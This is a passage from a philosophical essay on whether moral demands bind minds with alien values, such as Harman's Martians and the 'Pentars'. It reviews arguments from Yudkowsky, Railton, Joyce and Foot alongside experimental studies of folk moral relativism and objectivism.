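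Yudkowsky's defenders can also argue that his standard doesn't vary with anyone's opinion. If the Twins landed here and converted us all, torture and murder would be as wrong as before, because when we say "wrong" today we mean our present standard. A relativist who ties morality to what a society accepts must say that the conversion would change what is wrong.

This difference is real, but it answers only one worry people have about relativism. They don't want cruelty to become right because everyone comes to approve of it, and on Yudkowsky's account it can't. Many also want our morality to be better than the Twins' in a sense the Twins would have to respect. Yudkowsky can sincerely say that ours is better, but our own standard defines "better" too, and the Twins can say the same about theirs. Yudkowsky would reply that there is no neutral word to use instead, and that asking for one makes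 no more sense than asking how tall the tower is in no units. The critic may answer that relativists have always said this.

### Does it deserve the name of absolutism?

On Railton's, Brink's and Yudkowsky's views, the same moral demands apply to the guard, the collector and the pebble-sorters, even if they don't care about those demands or their societies reject them. These views are absolutist if absolutism means that there is one moral truth for everybody. Their defenders can add that this gives us most of what we need, because we can truly say that the collector did wrong, and we have our own reasons to stop him and to teach children not to be like him.

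They can also point out that the collector does make an error in one sense, since he acts wrongly, but he makes no error of reasoning. Having no reason to spare the prisoner doesn't entitle him to torture the man, just as not caring whether you live doesn't make a poisonous mushroom safe to eat.

Others will say that this leaves out the most important part of morality, its authority. When people tell the collector that he mustn't torture the prisoner, they usually think that the wrongness of torture settles what he is to do, not just that torture has a property he is free to find uninteresting. Joyce thinks that a demand without this authority isn't a moral demand at all, and Harman's stronger definition of absolutism requires everyone to have strong reasons to comply. By that definition, Railton isn't an absolutist, even if his moral facts are universal.

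If morality gives the collector no reason to obey, how much is lost depends on whether there is anything the collector ought to do, all things considered. In *Against Moral Unconditionalism*, Quintaneiro (2025) distinguishes what morality requires from what an agent ought to do, all things considered, and denies that philosophers have shown that the two always coincide. Morality might then forbid the torture even though the collector ought, all things considered, to go ahead, which is the result absolutists fear most.

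But Quintaneiro also reports David Copp's view that there are facts about what a person ought to do morally, prudentially, legally and so on, but none about what he just plain ought to do. If Copp is right, the collector morally ought to refuse, and no higher standard allows him to ignore morality. Prudence has no higher authority either, so he can't claim that he ought, all things considered, to take the stamp. Quintaneiro finds talk of many separate "oughts" absurd, and compares it to inventing a new "ought" for every politician who tells us how to vote.

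Kagan thinks there is little point in trying to settle whether a view counts as sceptical, because the answer depends on which features of morality a person considers essential. The same may be true of "absolutism". But people who disagree about the word may also want different things from morality. Railton's view is enough for someone who wants to condemn the collector truthfully, but not for someone who wants the collector to have made a mistake by his own standards, because the collector knew that what he did was wrong, wanted the stamp, and got it.

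## What do people think morality demands of very different minds?

Several of the arguments so far depend on what ordinary people mean when they call something wrong. Joyce thinks they attribute to morality an authority over everyone that nothing has, and concludes that their moral judgments are untrue. If people don't attribute this authority to morality, they aren't making the mistake he describes. Some defenders of moral facts also start from ordinary opinion. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) describe what they call the presumptive argument, that because ordinary people experience morality as a realm of objective truths, we have some reason to believe it is one until somebody shows otherwise.

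Philosophers on both sides have mostly assumed that people think this way. One way to check is to ask people about minds very unlike their own, since people share much of their morality with nearly everyone they meet.

### Harman's Martians

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking his students to imagine Martians who land on Earth. No weapon can hurt these Martians, they don't care about human beings in any way, and they have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming us. He asks the students whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us.

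Some students say that it wouldn't be wrong for the Martians to harm us. Others say that it would, and that the Martians have a moral reason not to. Harman reminds them that he asked them to suppose the Martians have no reason at all not to harm us. Some students then concede that harming us wouldn't be wrong. Others say they thought he meant only that the Martians had no self-interested reason, and that they don't see how the Martians could lack a moral one.

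Harman thinks a student who says at once that the Martians would do nothing wrong is very probably a relativist, and that a student who insists on the moral reason very probably isn't. He is also inclined to think that only a relativist would give in when reminded. He doesn't report how many students gave each answer.

His inference about the students who give in seems doubtful. A student might be an absolutist in Harman's strong sense, believing that moral demands apply to everyone and always come with strong reasons. If her teacher tells her to suppose that the Martians have no reasons, she should conclude that the demands don't apply to them. She can do this while believing that no such Martians are possible, just as she can work out what would follow if seven were even. An absolutist who took the instructions literally might say at once that harming us wouldn't be wrong.

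Harman also leaves out the answer Foot would have given in 1972, that harming us would be wrong even though the Martians have no reason not to do it. He asks students whether an act can be wrong if the Martians have no reason to refrain from it, and someone with Foot's view would say yes. It would be useful to know how many people agree with her.

### Judging with a Pentar

Psychologists usually ask instead whether two people who disagree about a moral matter can both be right. They call the answer that only one can be right "objectivist", and it was common in early experiments. In 2004 Nichols described John, who says it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who says it isn't. About 78 per cent of participants said that one of them was right and the other wrong. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley reported in 2008 that when participants learned that someone disagreed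 with them about a moral statement, 70 per cent said the other person was surely mistaken. Children gave objectivist answers even more often. When Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues told them about two girls who disagreed over hitting and kicking, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds said that only one girl could be right.

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that these answers depended on who was disagreeing. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, we assume one of them is wrong, but if one turns out to be Australian, we realise that both may be right.

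In the first of their six studies, they gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two cases. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students imagined that a classmate thought the act was wrong and that someone else thought it was permissible. For some students, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe of warriors, or a Pentar. Pentars are aliens who, rather like the stamp collector, have no interest in friendship or love and mainly want to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

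The students rated how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar, so on average they leaned towards thinking that the Pentar and the classmate could both be right about Horace.

The other five studies dealt with possible explanations of this result:

- American students might be unusually reluctant to criticise other cultures. But 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, although the difference between judges was much smaller.
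- Students might have corrected themselves if they had seen all the judges side by side. When 61 students at the College of Charleston did, their averages were 5.2 for Sam, 4.3 for the Mamilon and 3.7 for the Pentar.
- The students' answers might have depended on where they thought the crime happened. With 118 students, it made little difference whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian, but it still mattered who was judging them.
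- Students might think that both sides can be right about anything. At Duke University, 88 students considered a Mamilon who disagreed with a classmate. The average was 3.3 when the dispute was about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital. It was 5.5 when the dispute was about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.
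- By "wrong", students might have meant "unreasonable". Another 90 Duke students answered either whether one of the beliefs must be incorrect or whether one of the judges must lack good reason for it. Students who answered about incorrectness agreed less in the moral cases (2.9) than in the factual ones (4.7). Students who answered about good reasons did the opposite (4.4 and 3.0), so they seem to have understood the difference.

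*Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat this research. Florian Cova and colleagues published that attempt in 2018 and found the same effect in the same direction.

Children seem to start treating moral disagreements that involve aliens differently at about age nine. In *Children's Developing Metaethical Judgments* (2017), Marco Schmidt, Ivan Gonzalez-Cabrera and Michael Tomasello showed moral disagreements to 136 children aged four, six and nine. The nine-year-olds were more likely to say both sides could be right when the one who approved of the bad act was an extraterrestrial rather than a member of their own group. The younger children made no such distinction.

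These results are weaker evidence about what people think morality demands of aliens than they may appear, because the Pentar only gives his opinion of Horace and Dylan, who are human. Someone could think the Pentar's opinion is correct by Pentar standards and still think it would be wrong for a Pentar to kill a child. The results fit appraiser relativism, on which each of us judges by our own standards, better than the agent relativism that would excuse the collector.

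### What does the alien understand?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants had imagined the judges were considering different acts. A Mamilon who hears that Dylan stabbed someone might take it for a ritual that the victim had agreed to. He and the classmate could then both be right, but only because they have different acts in mind.

They first repeated the experiment online with 615 Americans. The pattern was the same, although this time the average for the Pentar was slightly above 4, the middle of the scale.

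| Average agreement that at least one judge must be wrong | Fellow student | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, first study | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, all judges side by side | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, repeat | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Sousa and colleagues then asked participants what they had assumed about the judges. Participants mostly assumed that a fellow American judge knew the victim didn't want to be hurt, but were less sure about the Mamilon and least sure about the Pentar. Those who assumed less understanding also gave fewer objectivist answers. But the judge's identity still affected the answers after the researchers allowed for this, so these assumptions may be only part of the explanation.

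The next study, with 244 people, changed the cases so that the murdered child was healthy and the man with the knife stabbed an innocent person against their will. The judge who approved also knew that Americans thought the act was wrong. Participants could say that only the judge who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. When both judges were American, 82 per cent of participants chose the objectivist answer, compared with 74 per cent when one was a Mamilon and 53 per cent when one was a Pentar.

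These figures are hard to compare with the earlier averages because so much had changed at once. In a third study, Sousa and colleagues therefore concentrated on what the alien understood. They used only the stabbing and told 238 people about one of three kinds of Pentar:

| What the Pentar is like | Share who said only the American who condemned the stabbing was correct |
|---|---|
| Has feelings like ours and understands that people hate being stabbed because it hurts | 74% |
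| Feels no friendship, love, pleasure or pain, but understands this | 70% |
| Neither has these feelings nor understands this | 48% |

So it mattered a great deal whether the Pentar understood the victim's pain, but very little whether he could feel pain himself. This is the best evidence here about how people would judge the stamp collector, who knows exactly how much the prisoner will suffer. It suggests most Americans would say the stamp collector was mistaken if he thought the torture was permissible.

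However, the descriptions differed in more than whether the Pentars understood pain. The Pentars who understood it also said that the stabbing was not wrong "even if it causes the innocent person undesirable pain", which may have made their opinion sound more monstrous. Their description also left out the pentagons, so nobody judged an alien who fully understood human pain but cared more about something else.

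It is also puzzling that people call an alien correct because he misunderstands, since someone who thinks that being stabbed is harmless has made a factual mistake. Sousa and colleagues suggest that participants treated the alien as judging a different, harmless act. Some participants may have been excusing him instead. One wrote that a being without such feelings couldn't tell right from wrong. We excuse infants for the same reason, without thinking their opinions are correct.

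In their last two studies, with 204 and 254 people, Sousa and colleagues asked about a Mamilon called Baako who acts on his own people's values. His society allows parents to kill healthy children they find ugly, and he suffocates his son or daughter for this reason. An outsider says that this is wrong whatever the Mamilons think. In the two studies, 88 and 92 per cent of participants agreed with the outsider. When the child was already suffering from a deadly, contagious disease, only 58 and 37 per cent agreed. So people mainly condemned the customs they thought unjust, rather than every strange custom.

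Baako is a better test of Harman's relativism than the Pentar because he acts on the values in dispute. If he has no false beliefs and could not reason his way to a different view, Harman would say that our demand doesn't apply to him. Few participants seem to have agreed, but they may have assumed that Baako, as a human father, knew on some level that he was acting wrongly.

### Are most people relativists after all?

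Pölzler and Wright reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought people easily confuse whether something is wrong with what kind of fact its wrongness is, so they explained the difference to participants and tested them on it. The participants then chose between theories of morality and between metaphors for it, such as that we discover moral facts or that cultures invent them. They also said who was right in disagreements about ten statements, on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty.

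In the general tasks, 77 per cent of answers were anti-realist, meaning they denied that any moral truths are independent of what people think. In the tasks about particular statements, nearly 90 per cent were anti-realist. Half of the 117 participants gave anti-realist answers almost every time, and none gave realist answers that consistently. Many seemed to think that moral truth depends partly on one's culture and partly on one's own opinion.

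Pölzler and Wright's results differ from earlier research partly because they counted realist answers more strictly. A relativist can agree that when two members of one culture disagree, only the one who agrees with the culture is right. So Pölzler and Wright counted an answer as realist only if the participant still said that one side was wrong when the two people came from different cultures and each agreed with their own culture. When they dropped this condition, the realist share of answers about particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

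This can't be the whole explanation, since the people who condemned Baako were also judging across cultures. The choice of cases probably matters too. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues note in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025) that 83 per cent of people in Goodwin and Darley's research gave an objectivist answer about robbery, but only 17 per cent did about euthanasia. Pölzler and Wright admit that they included nothing as extreme as murder or rape. But they did include racial discrimination, and only about 2 per cent of answers about it were realist, which is hard to believe of a country where people lose their jobs for it.

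The list of options may have affected the answers as well. When participants chose between six theories, 68 per cent picked an anti-realist one, but four of the six were anti-realist, so random choices would have produced almost the same share. The shares in the other general tasks were further above chance, and the participants had passed a series of attention checks. However, Pölzler and Wright excluded about a third of the people they recruited, and those who remained may have been more reflective than most.

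### Being right and being polite

Another possibility is that people say "both can be right" to show that they are tolerant. Moss and colleagues told 210 Americans about a man called John. Half read that John thinks there can be at most one correct answer when people disagree about morality, and half read that he thinks each person can be correct by their own standards. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant, kinder and a better person, and would rather have him as a neighbour or friend. A second study, with 200 people, found much the same, but participants also thought objectivists took morality more seriously.

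When the disagreement was about a particular issue, these judgments changed and depended on whether the participant agreed with the person's moral view. In another study, participants chose different answers depending on whether they were trying to impress someone who agreed with them or someone who didn't. Wanting to make a good impression could explain why people are generous to Mamilons and Pentars, since condemning a remote tribe can look narrow-minded. But when Moss and colleagues only told people that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers, it had no effect. So relativist answers seem to make a good impression, but there is little evidence that people give them for that reason.

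Participants may also misunderstand the question. Pölzler (2018), in *How to Measure Moral Realism*, points out that some may be expressing their moral views instead of describing what morality is like. A student who strongly agrees that somebody must be wrong about Horace may just mean that killing children is terrible. Pölzler also notes that many researchers gave participants no option to answer that neither side is right or wrong.

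Different measures don't always give the same results, either. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014), in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, gave 384 Americans one set of questions about whether people who disagree can both be right, and another about whether moral statements are true or false or just opinions. The two measures related differently to other beliefs, such as the belief that history tends towards moral progress. They suggest that the distinctions philosophers draw may be a poor guide to how everyone else thinks about morality.

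### The question about reasons

These experiments ask whether two judges can both be right. Even a perfect version would test only whether people think moral claims are true for everyone, and would leave out much of what philosophers disagree about, including whether morality has authority over everyone. Kant would say that only the classmate is right about Horace, and so would Foot, given her views in 1972. But Kant thought everyone's reason condemns such a murder, while Foot thought a murderer might have no reason to refrain.

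The Duke students' answers about good reasons don't fill this gap, because they were asked about reasons to believe that an act is permissible, not reasons to avoid doing it. Harman's classroom test comes closer, but he told his students that the Martians had no reasons, so he couldn't find out whether the students would have thought so themselves. This makes the students who protested interesting, because they found it hard to imagine an agent to whom morality gives no reason at all.

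A better experiment would describe a Pentar who fully understands pain and is about to torture a prisoner to obtain one more pentagon. Psychologists could ask separately whether this would be wrong of him, whether he has any reason not to do it, and whether he would be irrational to do it. People who said it would be wrong but that he had no reason not to do it would agree with Foot. People who said he had a reason not to do it but wouldn't be irrational if he did would agree with Scanlon. The students who told Nichols that a psychopath could understand morality and not care about it were answering a different question, about what motivates people.

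Joyce therefore has some support for the claim that people think certain acts are wrong no matter who does them, at least if the people are American and the acts are as bad as Baako's. These experiments give him much less support for the claim that people think everyone has a reason to refrain, which his argument also needs.

### What can opinion settle?

Brink, who also argues from common-sense moral thinking, is interested in what people presuppose when they argue about morality, and says that he isn't predicting the results of "a Gallup poll". What people presuppose may differ from what they say when asked. Similarly, most people use the past tense correctly but would explain it badly. Someone might tell a psychologist that everything is relative and then argue furiously that a foreign government must stop torturing prisoners. It would be reasonable to give more weight to that argument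 than to what they told the psychologist. But philosophers who say this need evidence about how people argue, and the evidence may not favour them.

Philosophers have had more practice with these questions, and most of them believe in moral facts. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. These figures don't show how many philosophers think that morality has authority over everyone, because moral realists such as Enoch and Railton disagree about whether people's reasons depend on their ends.

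Opinion is good evidence about what people mean by "wrong", and so about whether Joyce has described their mistake correctly. It is weaker evidence about whether they are right. If almost everyone believed that the Pentars had a reason to spare us, that might be because the Pentars do have one, or because human beings find the belief useful. A Pentar could learn something about human beings from the survey results, but he would still need to be shown what reason he has to spare us.
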